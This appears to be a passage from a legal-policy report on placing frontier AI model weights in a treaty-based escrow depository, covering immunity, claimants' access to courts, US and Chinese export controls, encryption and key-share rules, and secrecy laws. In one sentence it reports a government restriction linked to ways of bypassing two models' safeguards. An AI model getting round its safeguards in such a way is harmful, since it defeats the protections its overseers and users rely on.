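In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the immunity foreign governments have today. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the statute's words "same … as" make organisations' immunity change whenever that of foreign governments does. He noted that Congress could have set a fixed level of protection, as it did elsewhere in the Act by making organisations' property immune from search. Justice Breyer,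 dissenting, thought Congress had wanted to attract organisations to the United States, and that many of them could not do their work without buying goods and signing contracts.

An American judge could well treat escrow as commercial. The test is whether private parties engage in the same type of activity, and companies store source code for a fee. The depository could answer that no company holds models under an arms control treaty, but American courts judge an activity by its nature rather than its purpose.

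Even so, the claimant has to connect the case to the United States, and the Indian claimants could not. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their suit in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) because its core was the operation of a plant in India, although the IFC had made its lending decisions in Washington. The Supreme Court declined to rehear the case in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. After an earlier ruling in the same case, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* had predicted that not even a trickle of lawsuits would follow.

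A depository with an American office can take little reassurance from that prediction. If it stopped paying rent in San Francisco, the whole dispute would be in the United States. It could also be sued there over a wrongful release in Switzerland, because American courts can hear a case about a foreign act connected with commercial activity abroad if that act has a direct effect in the United States. This rule, which the claimants in *Jam* did not use, would certainly be relied on by a Californian developer whose weights went to China by mistake.

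A successful claimant would then look for property to seize. OpenJurist's *28 USC 1610* sets out federal rules that allow courts to seize a foreign state's commercial property in several situations, including when it was used for the activity behind the claim. By the logic of *Jam*, the same rules probably apply to an international organisation's office equipment or bank account. OpenJurist's *28 USC 1611* gives international organisations special protection, but only against court orders that would block payments to a foreign state.

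The depository's files are safer than its money. The 1945 Act, as reproduced in FindLaw's *22 U.S.C. § 288a*, makes an organisation's property immune from search and confiscation and its archives inviolable. Neither protection depends on how foreign governments are treated. Under restrictive immunity, the depository could therefore lose its American bank account without having to hand over the weights. This is not certain, because the court in *Jam* did not interpret the archives rule.

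All of this assumes the depository qualifies for protection. The definition in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 288* limits the Act to organisations in which the United States participates and which the President has designated. The President can also withhold or withdraw privileges, and President Reagan withheld some when he designated INTERPOL in 1983.

The litigation against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, shows how quickly a government's view of immunity can change. Victims of the Hamas attack of October 2023 and their families sued the agency in New York. Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) reports that the Justice Department first supported UNRWA's immunity and then, under the Trump administration, opposed it. In September 2025 the judge held that UNRWA was a subsidiary organ of the UN and so had absolute immunity.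 The judge did not have to follow the government's view and gave it little weight, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*.

The United States (2026) continued to contest UNRWA's immunity in a second case, in Washington. It argued in April that only the UN and its organs have absolute immunity, and that UNRWA is not such an organ. It said an organ of the General Assembly may perform only the Assembly's own functions, such as discussing problems and making recommendations, whereas UNRWA runs a large relief programme. Under the same argument, a vault created by the General Assembly would not have absolute immunity. An appeal in the New York case was pending in April.

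The Supreme Court said in *Jam* that the 1945 Act sets only default rules, and that an organisation's founding treaty can give it more immunity. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, point out that American courts do not automatically apply every treaty, and may need a statute from Congress first. Relying on the depository's treaty alone would therefore be risky, so A's implementing legislation should expressly grant absolute immunity.

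The treaty should also omit any clause providing that people may bring actions against the organisation. In *Jam*, such a clause led to an argument that the IFC had waived its immunity. The American courts did not treat it as a waiver, but there is no reason to invite the same argument. It would be simpler still for the depository to have no American office. A's government could collect the files at home and deliver them to Switzerland, so the depository would have no money or equipment in the United States for anyone to seize.

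### The technician who cannot go to court

The immunity that protects a depository can also stop people it harms from suing it. No Swiss judge can hear the dismissed technician's case, even if the depository broke the law. A neighbour injured by one of its vans could face the same obstacle.

This objection has legal force in Switzerland and Austria, which are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 gives everyone the right to have a tribunal decide disputes about their civil rights. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not parties.

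The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, had worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt since 1977 as employees of outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts refused to decide whether the two men were its employees.

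The European Court of Human Rights asked whether immunity served a legitimate aim and was proportionate to it. It accepted the aim as legitimate because immunity protects international organisations from interference by individual governments. A "material factor" in deciding proportionality was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. They could have gone to the agency's independent Appeals Board, which could decide whether they counted as staff, and they could have sued the companies that had hired them out. The Court unanimously found no violation, although the European Commission of Human Rights had earlier split seventeen to fifteen on the case.

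A weak internal tribunal may not be enough to preserve an organisation's immunity. Belgian courts refused to recognise the Western European Union's immunity in a case brought by a former employee because they did not consider its appeals commission independent. Belgium's highest court upheld that result in 2009.

The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Stichting Mothers of Srebrenica and Others v. the Netherlands* (2013) appears to support the opposite conclusion. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica, which the UN had declared a safe area. A small Dutch battalion under UN command failed to protect them. Relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts, which held that the UN was immune.

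The Strasbourg judges accepted that the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN, but declared their complaint inadmissible. They held that immunity had a legitimate purpose and was proportionate because the UN was acting under Chapter VII of its Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Letting national courts judge such operations would allow individual states to interfere with the UN's central task. The judges also held that the lack of another remedy did not by itself violate the right to a court, and that the gravity of the allegations did not remove the UN's immunity.

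The law professor Maria Irene Papa criticises the Srebrenica decision and argues that the Court could have made immunity conditional on another means of settling the dispute. Even if the decision was right about the UN, the depository should not rely on it. A dismissed technician's claim has little in common with a claim over a military operation authorised by the Security Council, and a Swiss judge would probably find *Waite and Kennedy* much closer to the technician's case.

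The depository's immunity may also expose H to claims, since people who cannot sue an organisation may sue the state instead. The relatives' case against the Netherlands continued, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the damage relating to about 350 of the men killed. H may therefore ask A and B to reimburse it if claims against the depository end up in its courts.

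### Giving claimants another way to be heard

Article 28 of Switzerland's Host State Act already deals with part of this problem. When the Federal Council signs a headquarters agreement, it must ensure that the organisation takes suitable measures to settle contract and other private-law disputes. The same duty covers disputes involving staff who have immunity because of their official position, unless the organisation waives that immunity.

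Article 28 does not require a particular tribunal or define a satisfactory settlement. It also places the duty on the Federal Council, so a claimant might struggle to enforce it directly. A and B should put the procedures in the founding treaty and repeat them in the host agreement. The FDFA's *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026) notes that immunity depends on both documents and on any separate protocol between the members.

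For staff disputes, the depository could accept the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears cases for dozens of organisations. Creating its own board would take longer, and the members would have to be independent of the director. Either body would also need to be open to agency workers like Waite and Kennedy, who worked at the European Space Agency but were not on its payroll. The technician's case might depend on who entered the vault and when, so the tribunal would need a secure way to examine access logs.

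Arbitration suits the builder and other suppliers. The Space Agency's rules provide for it in written contracts. But an arbitral award is of little use if the depository refuses to pay and is immune from enforcement. A and B could put money in a Swiss bank account to cover unpaid awards and waive immunity for that account alone. The builder could then collect from the account without seizing the disks.

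A pedestrian hit by the depository's van has no contract with it and therefore no arbitration clause. Liability insurance can cover such accidents if the injured person can claim directly from the insurer. Insurance would not solve the problem of wrongful release, because few insurers would accept the risk of a loss that could run into billions of dollars. For damage of this kind, the Space Agency's rules let a member state take the dispute to an international arbitral tribunal. State A could do the same on behalf of its developer.

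People whose private messages appear in the training records need somebody to review their complaints. An independent commission handles individuals' requests about the data INTERPOL holds. The depository could create a similar body with the power to order corrections and, under agreed safeguards, access to unencrypted records. Deleting a sentence from a sealed record would change its hash, so a correction would have to go in a separate note unless A and B approved a new version.

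Some claims will still belong in an ordinary court. The Space Agency's council must waive immunity when relying on it would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the agency's interests. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Privileges & immunities* says that heads of organisations in Geneva have a similar duty regarding their staff's immunity. A and B could give the depository's director the same duty for traffic accidents, unpaid bills and employment cases. The director should not be able to waive immunity for deposited material or key shares, so that no one can use a minor lawsuit to gain access to them.

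### What a court could make a commercial agent do

A commercial escrow agent has no immunity, and its clients cannot take away a judge's powers by contract. The agent's lawyers can object that a demand is too broad or ask the judge to limit who sees the file. If they lose, the agent must obey or face fines, and in some countries its managers could go to prison.

The novelist could ask a court to order the agent to give her experts the weights. The court could also forbid the agent to delete anything. In May 2025 an American judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A similar order could stop the agent from wiping a model when the treaty required the agent to do so.

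If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors' interests would conflict with B's. A court could freeze the agreed release while it decided who had the better right, or order the agent to give the file to the bankruptcy trustee. American law lets a software licensee keep certain rights after the developer goes bankrupt, including rights under a related escrow contract. B would not be a licensee, so it would not have this protection. If the agent itself went bankrupt, its creditors could try to take the disks.

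Escrow agents often protect themselves with a clause that lets them hand disputed property to a court and leave the claimants to argue over it. This is sensible for a house deposit, but it would move a frontier model from a specialised vault to whatever storage the court could arrange. Encryption would limit the damage if the agent had no key share, though a court could order other people in its jurisdiction to hand over their shares.

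The table assumes a treaty-based depository in Switzerland with the protections proposed above. A commercial agent would have none of the immunities in the third column.

| Claim | Likely forum | Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright owner wants the weights as evidence | American court hearing the case against the developer | Immunity from legal process; inviolable archives; a certified hash as a substitute | The court can order the developer to produce its own copy, or to request the deposit if the terms allow |
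| Developer's creditor wants to seize the weights | Bankruptcy court in A, then a Swiss court | Immunity from enforcement for everything held under the treaty | The trustee can still sell the original and dispute B's right to a release |
| Employee challenges a dismissal | ILO tribunal or an independent appeals board | Immunity from suit in Swiss courts | A court may refuse immunity if the alternative is inadequate |
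| Data-protection authority demands the training records | Internal data commission | Immunity from "every form of legal process"; exemption in Swiss law | Authorities elsewhere can investigate the developer |
| Builder wants payment | Arbitration | Immunity from suit and enforcement, except for the reserve account | The account may be too small |
| Developer seeks damages for a wrongful release | Arbitration between A and the depository | Immunity in Switzerland, and in A if Congress grants it | An American court might hear the claim without that legislation; money cannot restore secrecy |
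| American landlord sues over unpaid rent | American court | None if A grants only restrictive immunity | Local bank accounts and equipment are exposed |

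## Clearing export controls on model weights

The protections described so far begin when the file reaches Switzerland. A's developer must first send it from California, and if American law requires an export licence for the weights, a host agreement cannot provide one. The agreement binds only Switzerland and gives immunity only to the depository. A deliberate breach of the main American export statute can bring up to twenty years in prison, so the developer's lawyers will want more protection than the host agreement offers.

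American export law also applies to the file after it leaves the United States. Sending it from Switzerland to China is a re-export, which can require its own licence. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Geneva can also require a licence. In the running example, the law could apply when the developer sends the encrypted file, when a key share goes to the depository or to B, when inspectors open the model, and when the depository moves to another host.

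### American controls at the end of 2026

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses most exports, added some model weights to its control list. The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It required a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States and eighteen allied countries, which included none of the four candidate hosts.

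Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The announcement did not itself remove the rule from the regulations. In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* still mentioned 4E091, the rule's classification for model weights, and the law firm Pillsbury described companies as having to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

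The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also states that BIS had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights has been removed.

At the end of 2026, the American list has no entry specifically for model weights, and an unlisted item can usually go to Switzerland without a licence. Some recipients, including the companies and institutes on BIS's Entity List, need a licence even for unlisted items. BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on that list in March 2025, so B should not recruit its inspectors there.

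BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* links the order to reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for all users.

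Two weeks later the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

Such letters are a greater danger to a depository than the old list entry, 4E091. That entry stayed in the regulations for 22 months without being enforced, whereas an unpublished government letter cut users off from two leading models at once. A similar letter could arrive on the day a courier is due to take weights to Geneva.

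### Sending the encrypted file

BIS does not treat every encrypted transfer as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, section 734.18(a)(5) of its regulations, sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- the material is unclassified;
- end-to-end encryption protects it;
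- the encryption meets a named federal standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores it in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China.

A's developer could satisfy the last two conditions by encrypting the 2-terabyte file in its home country with approved software and sending the disk to Geneva. A technician there who copied the encrypted file would not receive an export either, because the section does not count access to properly encrypted material as a release.

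The storage condition is a problem for the alternative in which each rival hosts the other's model. A's encrypted weights would then be stored in China, so the rule would not protect them, however good the encryption was. Sending the file through a Chinese cable would be acceptable, since data in transit over the internet does not count as stored.

Now that 4E091 is gone, the developer does not need this rule for an ordinary deposit in Switzerland. It should meet the rule's conditions anyway, so that if BIS sent a letter requiring a licence to export the model, the developer could reply that moving the encrypted file is not an export.

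### Whether a key share defeats the encryption rule

The regulations' definition of end-to-end encryption creates a problem for an escrow. The data must stay encrypted between the originator and the intended recipient, and the originator must not give "the means of decryption" to any third party. The originator and the recipient can be the same person, so a developer that keeps the whole key complies easily, like a company that backs up its files on a foreign server. But the developer could then refuse to decrypt the model, and B would have gained nothing from the deposit.

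If the depository instead had the whole key and counted as a third party, the encryption would no longer meet the definition, and sending the file would have been an export. The developer might answer that the depository is the intended recipient. That could exempt the transfer of the file, but not the transfer of the key.

Section 734.19 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transfer of access information*, requires anyone who hands over access information, knowing that this will cause an unauthorised release, to have authorisation comparable to that for the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) added a definition of access information that includes decryption keys and passwords. A custodian with the whole key must therefore be someone to whom the developer could lawfully send readable weights.

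The parallel rule for military technology is stricter. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, the intended recipient must be the originator, an American in the United States, or a person authorised to receive the data. If the United States put frontier models on its munitions list, a foreign depository would need approval before it could receive an encrypted file under this rule.

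The running example is harder because the depository has only one of three shares, and the regulations do not mention key shares. The developer has a good mathematical argument, since a single share reveals nothing about the key. BIS could reply that the depository and B can open the file together without A, and that the scheme exists to let them do so.

BIS probably has the better argument once both shares have gone abroad. Otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by splitting a key and sending the halves to two accomplices. The developer should therefore get a licence or a written opinion from BIS before sending the second share to Beijing. A cautious developer would ask about both shares together.

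The treaty's conditions for opening the file can also affect whether the two shares need authorisation, because section 734.19 depends on the sender's knowledge. In these regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen. If the treaty provides for a test every six months, the developer knows that somebody will decrypt the model. But if B and the depository may open the file only after A breaks the treaty, the developer can say that it expects no release.

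Early delivery could help the parties. Under section 734.19, a key needs whatever authorisation the technology would need, and the natural reading is that the law in force when the key is transferred applies. If the weights need no licence in March, the developer should deliver the file and both shares then. A BIS letter imposing a licence requirement in October should not make those deliveries unlawful, but the requirement would apply to a replacement share sent in November. Any authorisation should expressly cover replacements, which are needed when, for instance, a key holder loses a device.

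### Opening the model before inspectors

Whether B's engineers can test the model without authorisation depends on what they see. BIS considers technology released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals that technology. Copying controlled weights off the machine would clearly need authorisation, and reading a log that showed how the developer had built the model might need it too.

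Querying a model remotely is different from receiving its weights. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

The depository cannot rely fully on that position, because its server would be in Geneva and the weights would already have left the United States. Its technicians, many of them foreign, might also have access to the decrypted copy. The June letter covered access to Anthropic's models as well as transfers of the files. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply.

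A secure enclave like the one OpenMined used to test Google's model would reduce the risk considerably. If the file is decrypted only inside the chip, neither B's engineers nor the depository's can read the weights. The inspectors would receive a short test result, which A could authorise in advance.

Testing also requires chips. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Testing a model on 64 of them would use about a million units, a twelfth of the limit.

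A site where Chinese developers also trained models could easily exceed the limit. It is less clear whether the rule covers Chinese government inspectors. The rule's summary refers to "companies", but the detailed description refers to any "entity", so the depository's lawyers should assume that it covers them.

### Could an existing exception be a model?

A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence each time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out one called GOV, which already covers three inspecting bodies: the IAEA, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

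Under the GOV exception, exporters may send goods and software to the IAEA in Vienna for official nuclear safeguards. The agency may then send them to any country if it keeps control of them and eventually returns them to its offices. That freedom would be very useful to a depository. But this part of GOV covers only "commodities or software", and BIS classified model weights as technology (the "E" in 4E091). If BIS restored the entry in the same form, even an AI depository inside the IAEA would need a different exception.

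The part for the chemical weapons organisation does cover technology. It allows foreign inspectors to see American equipment and hear controlled information from staff, as long as business secrets stay confidential. That is close to what B's engineers would do during a test. But this part excludes samples that inspectors collect in the United States, and a deposited model is more like a sample than like information heard from staff.

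American nuclear law is more lenient with samples. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Export of IAEA safeguards samples* exempts nuclear material in these samples from the usual export licence. An exemption for AI deposits could combine this treatment of samples with the chemical inspectors' permission to see technology.

GOV also covers "cooperating governments", but the depository could not use that part if China were a member. An international organisation qualifies only if all its members are governments on an approved list, and the regulation lists the UN and the World Bank as failing this test. An older Bureau of Industry and Security guidance page lists Switzerland, Austria and Singapore as cooperating governments. A developer might therefore find it easier to send a controlled item to a Swiss ministry than to a neutral vault nearby, which is the opposite of what A and B would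 want.

The most promising part of GOV covers agreements that the US government makes with a foreign government or international organisation. A developer can use it to export an item in support of such an agreement if:

- the agreement is authorised by law and in force;
- the head of the responsible US department, or a delegate, has approved the items, recipients and any limits on release in writing;
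- the developer has a contract with a US department to provide the items;
- the items are not controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons.

Chinese membership does not automatically rule out this part of License Exception GOV, which in the July 2026 regulations was one of the few exceptions still open for 4E091 weights going to entities headquartered in China. A's government could therefore contract with each developer and issue one written approval covering the file, the key shares, the tests and a possible move.

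GOV separately permits exports that a US department makes itself, but not those it makes only as a "transmittal agent" for somebody else. The previous plan for avoiding an American office had A's government collect the files and deliver them to Switzerland. To use this permission, the government should make the deposit as a party to the treaty rather than as a courier for the developer.

All of this depends on the US government's continued goodwill, because BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. It can also stop an export at any stage and order a shipment returned.

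### China's draft controls

China would also have to deposit models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

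The exemption for public technology would help with Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, but A would gain little from having those weights in a vault. A would want China's unpublished models, which the exemption does not cover. A sealed copy in Geneva is arguably not deployed, though sending it there might still count as exporting technology. Running it for American inspectors looks much more like overseas deployment.

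A Chinese developer could keep the model on a server in China and let the inspectors use it through an interface. The inspectors would then have to trust that the server was running the declared model, because they could not easily check.

Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry would then at least know that a deposit was coming and could object before the file left.

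Under China's general regulations on technology exports, an exporter of restricted technology needs a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations, and a licence after it signs the contract. If the AI list uses this procedure, a Chinese developer could need permission even to discuss terms with the depository. The two governments could save time by attaching a standard deposit contract to the treaty.

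China has also changed its export control list during a negotiation. In August 2020, while ByteDance was discussing a sale of TikTok's American business, the commerce ministry restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. A and B should therefore promise each other that later changes to their export rules will not stop a deposit.

China could plausibly make such a promise. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls is to prevent misuse. B's negotiators can argue that an escrow under an AI treaty serves the same purpose. They should still ask for an express exemption that also covers encrypted files, because China may not adopt anything like the American encryption rule.

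### The host's own controls and a move abroad

When the depository releases a file to B or moves to another country, the host's export law applies as well. In Austria that is the EU's dual-use regulation, which also covers making listed software or technology available online to someone outside the EU. The depository might need a licence if B's engineers in Beijing could download A's weights from a server in Vienna, but probably not if they came to Vienna and took home only a short test result.

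The EU regulation has no general exception for encrypted files, but a standing EU authorisation lets exporters send most listed items to a small group of countries, including Switzerland and the United States. Moving A's file to Geneva or returning it to California would therefore be much easier than sending it to Beijing.

The EU's common list has not had a separate entry for model weights, but a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for certain weapons or military uses. An Austrian ministry could therefore stop a release by letter, much as the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic. Swiss authorities have a similar power.

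Swiss privileges do not automatically exempt the depository from export controls. The Host State Act lists privileges under ten headings, which include customs duties but not export licences. Immunity might protect the depository from Swiss prosecution, but customs officers could still refuse to let a disk leave the country. The depository would then have to argue that its archives clause overrode the refusal.

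The UN's 1946 convention on privileges has a better rule, which exempts the UN from "prohibitions and restrictions on imports and exports" for articles it brings in or sends out for official use. The depository's host agreement should copy those words and add software, technology and data, because a judge might doubt that a file sent over a network is an article. The exemption should also cover material that a developer still owns.

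Suppose Switzerland later asked the depository to leave and Singapore offered it a site. The encrypted file could probably go there under the American encryption rule, provided the key shares had not already made it ineligible. The chips in the test machines would be harder to move. Since November 2026, advanced American AI chips have needed a licence for Singapore unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The depository, as a treaty body, could not meet that condition. It could take the disks and leave the test machines behind, but then it could not test a model until it got a licence.

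### A licence, an exemption or a treaty duty

Licensing officials will have reasons to hesitate even if their own government has signed the treaty. Brookings lists theft of model weights, covert access and a host government's power to compel disclosure among the risks of putting frontier AI abroad. It also warns that the laws of close allies do not always match American interests. The table compares ways to overcome that hesitation. It lists regulatory and statutory exemptions separately because a new government could cancel a regulatory exemption much more easily.

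| Method | How a deposit gets permission | What a new government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for each deposit | The developer applies, and officials review the model, recipients and conditions | Refuse the next application, or suspend licences already issued |
| Exemption in regulations | Any deposit that meets published conditions may go ahead | Withdraw the exemption, in the United States without notice |
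| Exemption in a statute | The same, but the legislature sets the conditions | Ask the legislature to repeal it, or look for another power that it does not cover |
| Treaty duty to authorise | Each state promises the others that it will permit deposits | Leave the treaty after giving notice, or break it |

Individual licences are the easiest way to begin because they need no new law. American licences normally last four years, which is long enough for a trial deposit. But departments can take up to 90 days to settle an application, and longer if they disagree and appeal to the President. If developers replaced their best models every few months, the vault could always be one version behind. A president who disliked the treaty could stall deposits without leaving it by having officials ask for more information about every application.

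An exemption in regulations would end the separate applications, but the history of 4E091 shows that developers can't rely on a regulation to reflect actual policy. Two days before companies had to comply with that rule, officials announced that they would not enforce it, and they could abandon an exemption just as quickly.

A statute would be more likely to survive an election. It should cover the letters that BIS sends to individual companies and state that the President's emergency economic powers do not override it. Otherwise a new administration could leave the exemption in place and block the deposit under a different law. Congress has excluded export licensing from most ordinary judicial review, so the statute should give a developer or the depository an express right to challenge a refusal in court.

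A treaty duty also binds later governments, and under international law a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. B would therefore have a valid complaint if A refused a licence. That complaint might not get the file out of California, because a licensing official would follow American law, and American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two conflict. States can also withdraw from treaties, as the United States did from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, six months after giving notice.

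China's leaders can change policy even though an election is unlikely to replace them. The commerce ministry could easily remove an exemption in its own list. If a treaty required the exemption, removing it would at least break a promise to A, and a national law would make it harder for the ministry to act alone.

The strongest arrangement is a treaty duty supported by a statute in A and an equivalent law in B, both in force before the first deposit. The treaty could include this clause:

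> Each Party shall authorise the deposit of material under this Treaty, the delivery and replacement of key shares, agreed tests and releases, and transfers to another host. Its export laws shall not prevent any of these acts. Authorisation given for deposited material shall continue after any change in those laws or any withdrawal from this Treaty.

A's legislature will find the last sentence hardest to accept, because it would let B receive a model after A had left the treaty. A might insist on no new releases after withdrawal. B could accept that limit if the notice period were long enough to complete any test or release already due, but six months might be too short if the parties first had to arbitrate whether the release conditions had been met.

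The clause also covers only export laws. It would not clear a classified model, which falls outside the encryption rule and is subject to separate secrecy laws.

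## Dealing with secrecy laws that forbid deposit abroad

An export licence for A's weights would not entitle a Swiss technician or a Chinese inspector to see an American state secret. Separate laws govern access to state secrets, and others restrict sending some unclassified data abroad. The developer may share its own trade secrets, but it could lose legal protection for them by handling them carelessly. A single deposit can raise all of these problems. The weights might be a trade secret, the training records might include millions of people's messages, and a military version of the model might be classified.

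| What the deposit contains | Who can authorise sending it abroad | What an unauthorised deposit could cost |
|---|---|---|
| State secrets | United States: the agency that classified them, or for nuclear weapons data the President, within limits set by Congress. China: the competent government department | United States: up to ten years in prison for disclosing defence information, and up to life for passing nuclear weapons data to help a foreign country. China: ordinarily five to ten years, with life or death in the gravest cases |
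| Data that may not leave the country | China: the Cyberspace Administration, after a security assessment. United States: the Justice Department, for large sets of Americans' sensitive data going to China | China: fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). United States: up to twenty years for a deliberate breach |
| Trade secrets | The owner, usually the developer | Up to fifteen years in the United States for an employee who sends them to benefit a foreign government, and permanent loss of protection if the contents become public |

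### When American law makes a model secret

Most frontier weights are not classified. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, and only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A model a company trained for its own customers normally does not meet the first condition. A model trained for the Defense Department could meet both, even if the training data were all public, because the order lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something new.

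Training a model on a classified document is riskier than including the document in a prompt. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a model trained on the document may be able to reproduce it, and the agency would very probably classify the weights at the same level as the document.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further, with a category called Restricted Data that covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Data can fall into this category even if the government does not own it and no official has stamped it secret. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author had worked from public sources and interviews. The government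 dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided how far the law applies to private work.

A model trained on weapons data at a government laboratory would almost certainly be Restricted Data. A commercial model that has derived similar facts from public physics is a harder case. The Energy Department could argue that the model's weights contain weapons data because anyone who holds them can extract it. But on that reading, every sufficiently capable model would be Restricted Data from the moment it was created, including models anyone can download. A's developer should get a written ruling from the department before sealing the file.

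Testing the model could raise more secrecy problems than depositing it. If B's engineers asked the model to design a warhead and it succeeded, the answer might be Restricted Data even if the weights were not. The machine should report only a score for such questions.

Congress has relaxed a secrecy law for arms control before. In 1994 it amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the President could share some nuclear weapons data with another country for purposes such as accounting for warheads. Congress had Russia in mind, but the United States and Russia never completed the agreement that the sharing required.

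### China's secrecy and data laws

China's State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024 and in force since that May, covers matters of national security and national interest that officials have classified by a legal procedure. These matters include science and technology, so the law can apply to a private company's work. Nobody may carry or send a medium containing state secrets out of China without approval from the competent department. If it is unclear whether something is secret, the national secrecy administration or its provincial counterpart decides. The revised law also requires government bodies to protect data that becomes secret once combined, similar to the American rule on collections. A Chinese developer may therefore be unable to tell from its own files whether its model is a state secret.

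Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must pass a security assessment before they export "important data", even if it is not secret. Important data is data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Since March 2024, companies have been able to assume that their data is not important unless the authorities have told them otherwise or published a notice. A notice designating model weights as important data would therefore make their export subject to the assessment.

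Article 36 of the same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. This ban probably does not cover giving data to a treaty depository. "Foreign" most naturally describes an organ of another state, and China would be a member of the depository. The depository also would not decide cases or punish anyone. But Chinese officials could argue that it exists to expose treaty violations, and that American inspectors who tested a Chinese model there might report to the Commerce Department, which enforces export law.

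The article requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so the AI treaty could avoid the argument by naming the authority that approves deposits and stating that the depository is not a foreign enforcement body. The treaty would still need to deal with important data and state secrets separately.

American law has a comparable restriction. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has limited transactions that give China access to large sets of Americans' health, location or other sensitive data. Training records could easily contain such data. The rules exempt transactions that an international agreement requires or authorises, so a treaty that did either for the deposits would solve this problem.

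China has compromised on access to secret records when the alternative was costly. For years, its audit firms cited secrecy law in refusing to show American regulators their working papers on Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors read the papers in Hong Kong that autumn. Because the papers stayed on Chinese territory, the episode is better evidence that China would accept a vault at home that foreigners could visit than that it would agree to a deposit in Geneva.

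### Whether a sealed file is still a trade secret

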